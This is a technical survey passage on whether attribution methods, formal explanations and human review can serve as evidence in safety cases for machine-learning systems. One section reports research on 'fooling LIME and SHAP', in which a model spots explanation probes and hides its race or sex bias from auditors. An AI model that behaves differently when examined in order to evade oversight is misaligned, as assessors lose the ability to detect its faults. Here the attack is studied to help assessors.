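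Their main theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of reference cases, called the baseline. The second is linearity, which means that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference case to the real one.

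The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A gearbox model with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the input is vibration, which runs from 0 to 10, with every value equally common in the baseline. Today's reading is 5, and the crew want to know how the predicted probability of failure changes between 4 and 6. Because there is only one input, completeness means its score must equal the model's output at 5 minus its average output over the baseline. Here are three possible models.

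| Model | Output below 4 | Output from 4 to 6 | Output above 6 | Average | Score at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.4 | climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falling | 0.6 | drops from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 0.5 | stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three models output 0.5 for today's reading, and vibration has a score of 0 in all three. A crew who took that score to mean that vibration makes no difference would be right only about the flat model.

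The general proof uses the same trick:

1. Choose two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling near the current reading.
2. Draw each behaviour inside the range of interest and leave the rest of the curve open.
3. Bend the outer parts until both models have the same score. This is possible because the score depends on the average over the baseline, which includes readings outside the range.
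4. Give the user only the score. Since it is the same for both models, the user has no basis for answering differently.

Let *h* be the probability that a user who gets this score answers "falling". The user is right about the falling model with probability *h* and about the rising model with probability 1 − *h*, so the two probabilities add up to exactly 1. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all falling models, and specificity the lowest chance over all rising ones. Neither can be higher than the chance for the model in this pair, so

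$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who tosses a coin without looking at the model does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

This result concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such pairs of models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient. Under their conditions, the sign of the score disagreed with the true direction of change at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on eight data sets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case.

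The theorem does not apply to some methods and models. Attribution recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly. The gradient, the model's slope at the current input, is reliable for sufficiently small changes to that input. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better than guessing for tabular data, but not for images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that models trained on tabular data are often quite simple. If so, that also gives some support to Rudin's view that interpretable models could replace them.

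The most dependable method is to change the input and run the model again, many times. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five randomly chosen trials would detect such a sensitivity about 92% of the time and would never report one that did not exist. When ten inputs change together, a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials, and the number of trials required grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

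Engineers writing a safety case should state a precise goal before choosing an explanation. If the goal is, for example, "a 5% change in these ten pixels moves the output by no more than 1%", they can often test it directly and may not need an attribution score.

### A counterexample with two inputs

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether SHAP scores identify which inputs determined a particular output. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in 2023 that even exact Shapley values can misidentify these inputs. The example below uses numbers from *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024).

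In a hypothetical drone, a model takes two binary inputs and outputs a heading correction in degrees. The first input is 1 when the satellite signal is good and 0 when it isn't. The second is a reading from a backup sensor. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Satellite signal | Backup sensor | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An assessor wants to explain why the correction is 1 when both inputs are 1. The satellite signal alone determines this output, since the correction is the same in the last two rows whatever the backup sensor reads. To calculate the Shapley values, let *v* be the average correction when only some of the inputs are known.

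| Known inputs | Corrections to average | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Satellite signal | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Backup sensor | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The satellite signal can come first or second, and each order has a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{satellite}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.5) = 0.25 - 0.25 = 0$$

The backup sensor gets

$$\phi_{\text{backup}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.5 + 0 = 0.5$$

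The two values correctly add up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average. Losing the satellite signal would change the correction from 1 to 2, while a backup sensor failure would leave it at 1. But an assessor would conclude from the two values that only the backup sensor contributed. The assessor might then accept a drone with no protection against losing the satellite signal and spend the testing budget on the backup sensor.

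*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes this as one of four ways that exact Shapley values can mislead. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the only irrelevant input to a four-input decision tree has the largest Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues proved that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function for which an irrelevant input has a score as large as any other. Similar examples exist for models whose output never changes abruptly.

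These proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how common they are in practice. On six small decision trees, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases. The researchers took these trees from earlier work on misleading scores, so the rate for ordinary models could be much lower.

A defender of SHAP could reply that Shapley values measure something other than relevance to one output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that earlier researchers had promoted the values on the grounds that an input with no influence on the prediction scores zero. The objection still has some force, because the backup sensor does matter when the satellite signal fails, and its score of 0.5 correctly reflects an average that includes those situations. But the score will still mislead an assessor who asks why the drone made this particular correction.

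In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the same three researchers trace the problem to the choice of *v* and keep the Shapley formula. One of their replacements sets *v* to 1 if the known inputs guarantee the output, and to 0 otherwise. In the drone example, *v* is 1 when the satellite signal is known and 0 when it isn't. The satellite signal adds 1 whichever input becomes known first, so it scores 1 and the backup sensor scores 0. The researchers prove that an input scores zero under this definition exactly when it is irrelevant.

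The disadvantage is that the calculation is computationally hard, even for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values a computer can find quickly. A variant that needs less computation ran about as fast as SHAP and made no ranking errors on the six trees, but it has no such guarantee. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the stricter definition for new scores and notes that this definition connects attribution with methods that select a set of inputs.

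### Explanations with a proof

The corrected score depends on a yes-or-no question: do these inputs guarantee the output? Formal explanation methods answer this directly. For a model *f* and an input *x*, a set of inputs *S* is a sufficient reason if, for every alternative input *x′*,

$$x'_S = x_S \;\text{ and }\; |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j \notin S \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(x') = f(x)$$

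In words, the output stays the same as long as the inputs in *S* keep their values and no other input changes by more than *ε*. Under the definition in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the reason is minimal if removing any single input from *S* would break the guarantee. In the drone example, the satellite signal alone is a minimal sufficient reason.

A sufficient reason can't leave out an input that matters within the chosen limits. Suppose a skin-disease model gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. An ordinary explanation might include only the lesions and hide the bias. A sufficient reason would have to include skin tone if changing it within those limits could alter the diagnosis.

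*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds these reasons with a solver, a program that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. Its illustration starts with nine fixed inputs. VeriX frees input 1, and the solver proves that no permitted change to it could alter the output, so input 1 stays free. The same happens with inputs 2 and 3, each checked with the earlier inputs also free to change. When VeriX frees input 4, the solver finds a combination of changes to inputs 1 to 4 that alters the output. VeriX therefore fixes input 4 again, and the combination becomes a counterfactual explanation. After all nine checks, inputs 4, 5 and 8 remain fixed and form the minimal sufficient reason.

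Because each check covers infinitely many inputs, the solver calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the gap between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival. If the bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the prediction. Otherwise, the solver splits the problem in two, usually by choosing one of the network's ReLU units, which output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged. It treats the unit's input as negative in one subproblem and positive in the other, then calculates tighter bounds for each. Large networks are difficult to check because the number of subproblems can double with each round of splitting.

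The order of the checks also affects the size of the reason, because a minimal reason is not always the smallest one. On images of handwritten digits, VeriX's reasons averaged 181 of the 784 pixels when it released the least influential pixels first, and 294 when it released them in random order. VeriX took about three minutes to explain a digit and 14 minutes to explain a traffic sign, while LIME took less than ten seconds for either.

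Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, an earlier method for picking out parts of an image that should be almost sufficient for the prediction. They placed the parts Anchors picked out over other images, 1,000 times for each explanation. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee covers only changes of at most 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for signs. The comparison is unfair to Anchors because a new background can change pixels completely.

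### The scale that formal explanations have reached

Early work used tiny networks, some with a single layer of 15 or 20 units, and minimal explanations remained difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLU units. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time, partly by checking inputs in batches.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban introduced a method called FaVeX in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). It reuses work from one check in the next and looks for counterexamples close to those it nearly found earlier. On small networks, it was up to 16 times as fast as the earlier search strategies.

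On larger networks, the main obstacle is that the solver times out. If it can't decide a check within the time limit, the older approach adds the input to the explanation and keeps it fixed in later checks. De Palma and colleagues put such inputs in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later checks, which makes real counterexamples easier to find. The output is still guaranteed if all the inputs in the explanation, including the unknown ones, stay fixed. The table gives average times per image with a limit of 60 seconds per check.

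| Network | ReLU units | Parameters | Images | Older definition | With an "unknown" group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 24,600 | 218,000 | Digits | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Three layers | 24,600 | 218,000 | Small photographs | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| Seven layers | 230,000 | 17.2 million | Digits | 4 hours | 74 minutes |
| Seven layers | 230,000 | 17.2 million | Small photographs | 7.1 hours | 109 minutes |

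The averages for the seven-layer network come from only three images of each kind. Its explanations were also large, containing on average 457 of the 784 pixels for digits. The solver found a counterexample for fewer than half of these pixels and timed out on the others, so some of the others may not have mattered. Both networks had been specially trained to make their behaviour easier to verify, and many deployed networks have not been.

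*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that discards many irrelevant inputs together, so the result no longer depends on the order of the checks. The paper reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium to large networks, and the method can estimate how far an explanation is from a truly minimal one. Some of the team work at Airbus, which suggests that at least one manufacturer of safety-critical systems is interested in such proofs.

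By 2026, formal explanations could be computed for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units, but only for small images, and each explanation took an hour or more for the largest networks. At 109 minutes per image, a single graphics processor would need about seven and a half years to explain every image from one hour of driving at ten images a second. Such explanations are fast enough for engineers to examine selected cases before deployment or after an accident, but far too slow for a driver or pilot to use.

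### What a proof leaves out

A sufficient reason guarantees that one output will stay the same, whether or not the output is correct. VeriX explains wrong predictions in the same way as right ones. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof may establish only that the mistake is stable. The proof also gives no failure rate, because it covers one case and its close neighbours and doesn't show how often such cases occur.

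The choice of *ε* can decide the result. For one image of a zero, no pixel mattered when each could change by only 1%, so there was nothing to explain. As Wu and colleagues allowed larger changes, more pixels became essential. An engineer therefore has to justify the value of *ε* from the conditions in which the system will work. This is difficult for images, since the changes caused by rain or a pedestrian's unfamiliar coat do not fit a single limit on how much each pixel can change.

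Researchers can easily claim more than a proof supports. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a model that uses a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. The explanations included the painted lines and some of the empty ground between them, which is plausible because the absence of a line is also informative. With *ε* at 5%, they suggested that the estimates would remain acceptable under modest changes, such as changes in brightness with the weather. But the guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation stay unchanged, and a change in brightness would alter those too. To support the claim about weather, they would need to prove that the estimate is stable when every pixel can change.

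One output may also have several minimal reasons. If a car brakes when either of two sensors detects an obstacle, and both do, each sensor's reading is a sufficient reason by itself. The solver releases one reading and returns the other, so an assessor who sees only that result might think the released sensor has no effect.

The proof also covers only the numbers given to the model, and someone must separately establish what those numbers mean. Suppose a solver proves that a low reading for metal in the oil is enough for the gearbox model to output "fit to fly". The proof could be correct even if the gearbox is failing, because a mechanic could have changed the oil the day before and removed the metal with it.

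## Controlled tests of explanation methods

Formal proofs are still too slow for most large networks, so an engineer who wants to use an ordinary explanation method as safety evidence has to test it. In a safety case, the method acts as a fault detector. Somebody looks at the explanations and decides whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. Two numbers describe how good a detector is:

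$$\text{detection rate} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{fault}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no fault})$$

A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a method that made every model look faulty would detect 100% of faults. Suppose an assessor examines 100 gearbox models, ten of them faulty, using a method with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The assessor would reject nine faulty models and 27 sound ones, so three out of four alarms would be false. If the two rates are equal for a type of fault, the explanations do not help the assessor detect it. Few published experiments measure both rates.

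### Shortcuts found in real models

The best-known successes involve shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. It compared two accurate image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model, trained on a standard set of photographs. For pictures of horses, the neural network's saliency maps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed.

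The researchers then checked this by changing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found similar faults in models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They followed a common practice of the time and took positive and negative images from different sources. The positive images came from a collection of 408 from publications and websites, and the negative ones from about 112,000 taken at a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources could therefore help a model predict the disease. The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

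Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that distinguish left from right. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image increased by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

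In this case, explanations showed that the models also used the position of the patient's shoulders. Testing at a second hospital might have missed this because the same difference in position existed in the second set of X-rays, and such a shortcut can raise a model's score at both hospitals.

In both studies, the saliency maps only raised a suspicion, which the researchers confirmed by changing the input. An assessor should give much less weight to a map without such a check. For example, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight monitor wires and annotations, but describes these only as possible shortcuts.

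### Why finding one fault is not enough

The neural network that had correctly highlighted the horse and rider also had a fault. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected saliency maps for all 20 types of object by eye. They found it with SpRAy, a method that calculates maps for many images, groups similar ones and shows the groups to a person. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

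These studies can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the models had. Even a method that finds each fault independently with a probability of 0.8 will find all three faults in a model only 51% of the time. Finding one fault may be a reason to expect others, since careless data collection can create several shortcuts at once, as it did with the X-rays.

### Faults planted on purpose

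Researchers can measure what an explanation method misses by deliberately introducing a fault into a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed birds on sky backgrounds and dogs on bamboo forest backgrounds, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

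One test compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a less strict ideal map, but that map was easier to match because it was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background. Most of the methods seemed to reveal the model's shortcut, which was to rely on the background.

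The same methods were poor at detecting a different fault. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, then compared each mislabelled image's map with the one from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the fault. A detection rate therefore applies only to the kind of fault tested.

An engineer checking a real model usually doesn't know what to look for, unlike the researchers in the background experiment. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of predictions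 to that class, and as sound if none of the cues switched more than 10%.

The table gives the similarity scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model with tag present, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
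| Sound model with tag present, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models, no tag present | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, all four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, which is encouraging. But the second row shows that they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, which could cause false alarms. The third row represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. With guided backpropagation, the faulty model's maps looked much like the sound model's. The other three methods produced less similar maps, but this would hardly help an engineer who has no sound copy of the model for comparison.

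All four methods struggled to detect the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. TCAV, a concept-based method, detected the tag and the stripes if someone tested for those concepts, and it seemed less prone to false alarms, but it also missed the blur. These results are similarity scores and statistical tests, so they don't show how often an engineer would reach the right verdict.

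A saliency map can highlight only parts of the image being classified, so it can't point to a cause that appears only in the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in the training images of a classifier that distinguished sheep from another category. When the classifier got an image without the patch wrong, the popular saliency method Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the cause, but a method that traced the prediction back to regions of the training images highlighted the patch.

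*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation.

### Planted-fault tests in 2026

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes one of the few experiments to report both detections and false alarms. The researchers planted five cues in sets of sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method, which looks for concepts that recur across many explanations, found all four. It clearly named three but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. The result is good and the test was well designed, but it was small. A method with a true detection rate of only 47% would find all four shortcuts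 about one time in 20.

SpRAy, the method that found the aeroplane fault, did less well when other researchers retested it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used nine versions of five image data sets, most with a cue that the researchers had planted or strengthened. The models' faults were severe; on one set of artificial images, a model scored 97.5% on validation data that contained the same shortcut as the training data, but 51.1%, about the same as guessing, on balanced test data.

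Delzer and Bender wanted SpRAy to separate the images with the cue from those without it. On four of the nine versions, it did not separate them well enough to be useful. Some of the successes needed extensive tuning, and the researchers doubt that someone unaware of the cue could have repeated them.

Explanations were more useful for repairing the models. The CFKD method generates counterfactual images and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label. On the artificial images, this raised average accuracy across the groups of images from 51.1% to 94.5%. CFKD gave the best result on six of the nine versions but made no difference on one set of tissue images. The teacher was a model trained on unbiased data. It stood in for a human expert, who might be slower and less consistent. Bender also led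 the original work on CFKD, so an independent retest would be worthwhile.

### Randomising the model

A simpler test needs no planted cue. If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this as follows:

1. Calculate a saliency map for a trained network.
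2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and calculate the map again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same map throughout. In the Integrated Gradients map, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, so someone judging by eye could easily have thought the explanation was still valid. But the correlation between the new and original scores fell to zero when their signs were taken into account.

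In a second test, the researchers trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model.

The randomization test was an important warning about visually appealing saliency maps, but it's a weak test of whether they help people detect faults. A network with random weights predicts so badly that nobody needs a saliency map to notice the fault. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps made of random noise easily get high scores. It also argues that the test can give a map a higher score for changing when the model's output has hardly changed.

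Failing the test may not be conclusive either. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results depended on the images and task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. An assessor could reasonably use randomisation to identify methods that need more scrutiny, but shouldn't accept a method just because it passes.

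### Models built to deceive

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to hide the fault, but a supplier who wants approval for a product may have a reason to. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how this can be done.

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP try out on a model are unrealistic. For the gearbox model, they might include severe vibration combined with cold oil and no metal, which perhaps never occurs in a working helicopter. A model that can recognise such inputs can behave well only when someone is explaining it. Let *f* be the biased model that the supplier wants to use and *ψ* a harmless one. The disguised model *e* is

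$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To build the disguise, Slack and colleagues altered real records, trained a classifier to tell the altered records from the originals, and used its output to choose between the biased model *f* and the harmless model *ψ*. Each biased model relied entirely on one forbidden input, race or sex. The harmless models used one or two irrelevant decoy inputs or, for the credit data, loan payments as a share of income. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the disguise removed the forbidden input from first place in the explanation.

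| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Violent crime by community | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

An assessor who looked only at LIME's top-ranked input would never detect the bias on the first two data sets. SHAP was harder to fool. The models built to fool it agreed with the original biased models on only 75% to 91% of new records, so they had lost some of the behaviour they were supposed to hide.

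The disguised model has to stay biased on real data, so an assessor could still find the bias by comparing its outputs for real records that differ only in race. This would be harder for an assessor who didn't know which input to suspect.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who runs several explanation methods and trusts whatever they agree on may often find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree.

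Krishna and colleagues turned the interviews into six measures of agreement. Suppose LIME's top three inputs for a gearbox are vibration, metal and temperature, in that order, while SHAP's are metal, vibration and engine load. The methods share two of their top three inputs, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Neither shared input has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0. Other measures are based on whether the methods agree that an input raises or lowers the prediction, or on how similarly they rank a set of inputs the user has chosen.

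"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in broadly opposite orders. On news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

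In one study, data scientists were shown pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Gradients and Shapley values measure different things, so they can disagree even when both are correct. An assessor should first check whether the methods being compared measure the same thing. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful, because a developer can train a model to increase it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) showed.

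*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines why SHAP explanations disagree, using four tabular data sets with between 392 and 45,960 records. Differences between models generally caused more of the disagreement on small data sets, while SHAP's random sampling caused more on large ones. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), different types of model got different SHAP scores even when their predictions matched. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so this is not necessarily an error. But engineers can't assume an explanation still holds after they replace a model with an equally accurate one.

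Krishna's methods also still lack some basic behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changed the inputs to a set of equally good models and found that neither LIME nor SHAP always gave the right direction of change, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

### Whether fidelity scores are reliable

Real models don't come with a list of correct explanations, so researchers often estimate fidelity by deleting inputs. They remove the pixels with the highest scores first and measure how quickly the prediction falls. They can also start with an empty image and insert the highest-scoring pixels first, in which case the prediction should rise quickly. Averaging over *n* steps gives a single score:

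$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_k^{\text{ins}}) - f(x_k^{\text{del}})\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model's output for the predicted class, and the two images are the results of *k* steps of insertion and *k* steps of deletion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the calculation needs only the model, not a correct explanation to compare with.

The main objection to deletion tests is that the prediction score may fall because the altered image is strange, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. Each deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, such as black, grey or a blur of its neighbours, and an X-ray full of black squares is unlike anything in the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the choice of replacement. A developer could therefore pick the replacement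 that favours a preferred method.

One remedy, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to delete the highest-scoring pixels from every training image and train a new model on the altered images, so that it is used to the blanks. If its accuracy hardly falls, the pixels can't have been very important. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) summarises the original 2019 results, in which many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. But Krishna and colleagues note that people often have to explain models they can't retrain. The new model may also learn to use different pixels, so ROAR partly measures what information the data contain rather than what the original model used.

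Another approach compares saliency maps with the regions an expert would mark. On one chest X-ray benchmark, all seven methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists. That matters if doctors will use the maps to locate disease, but it is weak evidence of whether the maps are faithful to the model. For example, if a COVID-19 model relies on hospital markers in the images, a faithful map will highlight those markers and get a low score.

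*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the inputs that determine the correct answer from those the model uses. Its data are artificial, so researchers can remove an input without creating an unnatural example.

Some artificial benchmarks don't distinguish between the inputs that matter in the data and the inputs the model uses. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses data with 20 inputs, of which only five matter in the simplest version, and calculates the correct scores from the formula that generated the data. If the trained network has learned to use one of the other 15 inputs, the benchmark will penalize an explanation that reveals this. The benchmark includes only examples that the network classifies correctly, which probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead provides models whose formulas are known, so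 the correct scores describe the model itself, although they still depend on the choice of a baseline input.

Deletion and insertion scores are still common despite these objections. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses them on 1,000 images, with two types of replacement to check how much the choice affects the scores. Reporting both is better than reporting only one.

LIME has a related problem with tabular models. Its explanations usually come with a measure of how well its simple formula fits the model near the input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact numbers with ranges, as if "oil at 83 degrees" became "oil between 80 and 90 degrees". LIME's scores for the inputs changed, but the measure of fit stayed almost constant, so an engineer who monitored only the fit would not have noticed that the explanation was different.

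## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Many safety arguments for machine learning rely on a person noticing when an output is wrong. A doctor can ignore a bad diagnosis, and a pilot can choose a different airport, so the model doesn't have to meet the safety target alone. Some laws also require human oversight. Developers hope that explanations will help people catch errors. Tests of saliency maps on planted faults can't show whether explanations help operators, because an operator has to judge one case at a time, often quickly, without an engineer to change the input and rerun the model.

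### What a safety argument has to show

Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong output and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a correct one. An explanation works as a safety measure if people who see it reject more of the wrong outputs in time to act, without rejecting too many correct ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model judges whether 10,000 gearboxes are fit to fly and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. Inspectors catch 60% of the errors, so 80 get through, or 0.8% of the gearboxes. The developer then adds fluent, persuasive explanations. The inspectors trust the model more and catch only 50% of the errors, so 100 get through, or 1.0% of the gearboxes.

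Greater trust also has a benefit. Suppose the inspectors used to reject 5% of the correct outputs and now reject 3%.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 | 100 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 490 | 294 |
| All mistaken decisions | 570 | 394 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 94.3% | 96.1% |

An experiment that measured only accuracy would count these explanations as a success, even though a quarter more errors got through. Which version is safer depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that people catch, *r* the share of correct outputs they reject, and *k* the harm from a wrongful rejection as a fraction of the harm from an accepted error. The expected harm per case is

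$$H = e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r\,k$$

The two versions do equal harm when *k* is about 0.10. Grounding a sound helicopter for a second inspection probably does far less than a tenth of the harm of flying a failing one, so the persuasive explanations would do more harm here. The result could be different for an emergency braking system, where overriding a correct output might kill someone.

Errors that people notice too late don't count towards *c*. If inspectors notice 60% of the errors but notice a quarter of those only after take-off, *c* is 45%. Even a catch rate of 60% only cuts the number of errors by a factor of 2.5, which is a small contribution towards the strictest safety targets.

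### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most direct tests with professionals. The study asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose whether hospital patients' acute respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician was to judge two written cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations.

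Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the trial can't exclude a useful effect, but a safety case can't rely on it as evidence of one. The faults were visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

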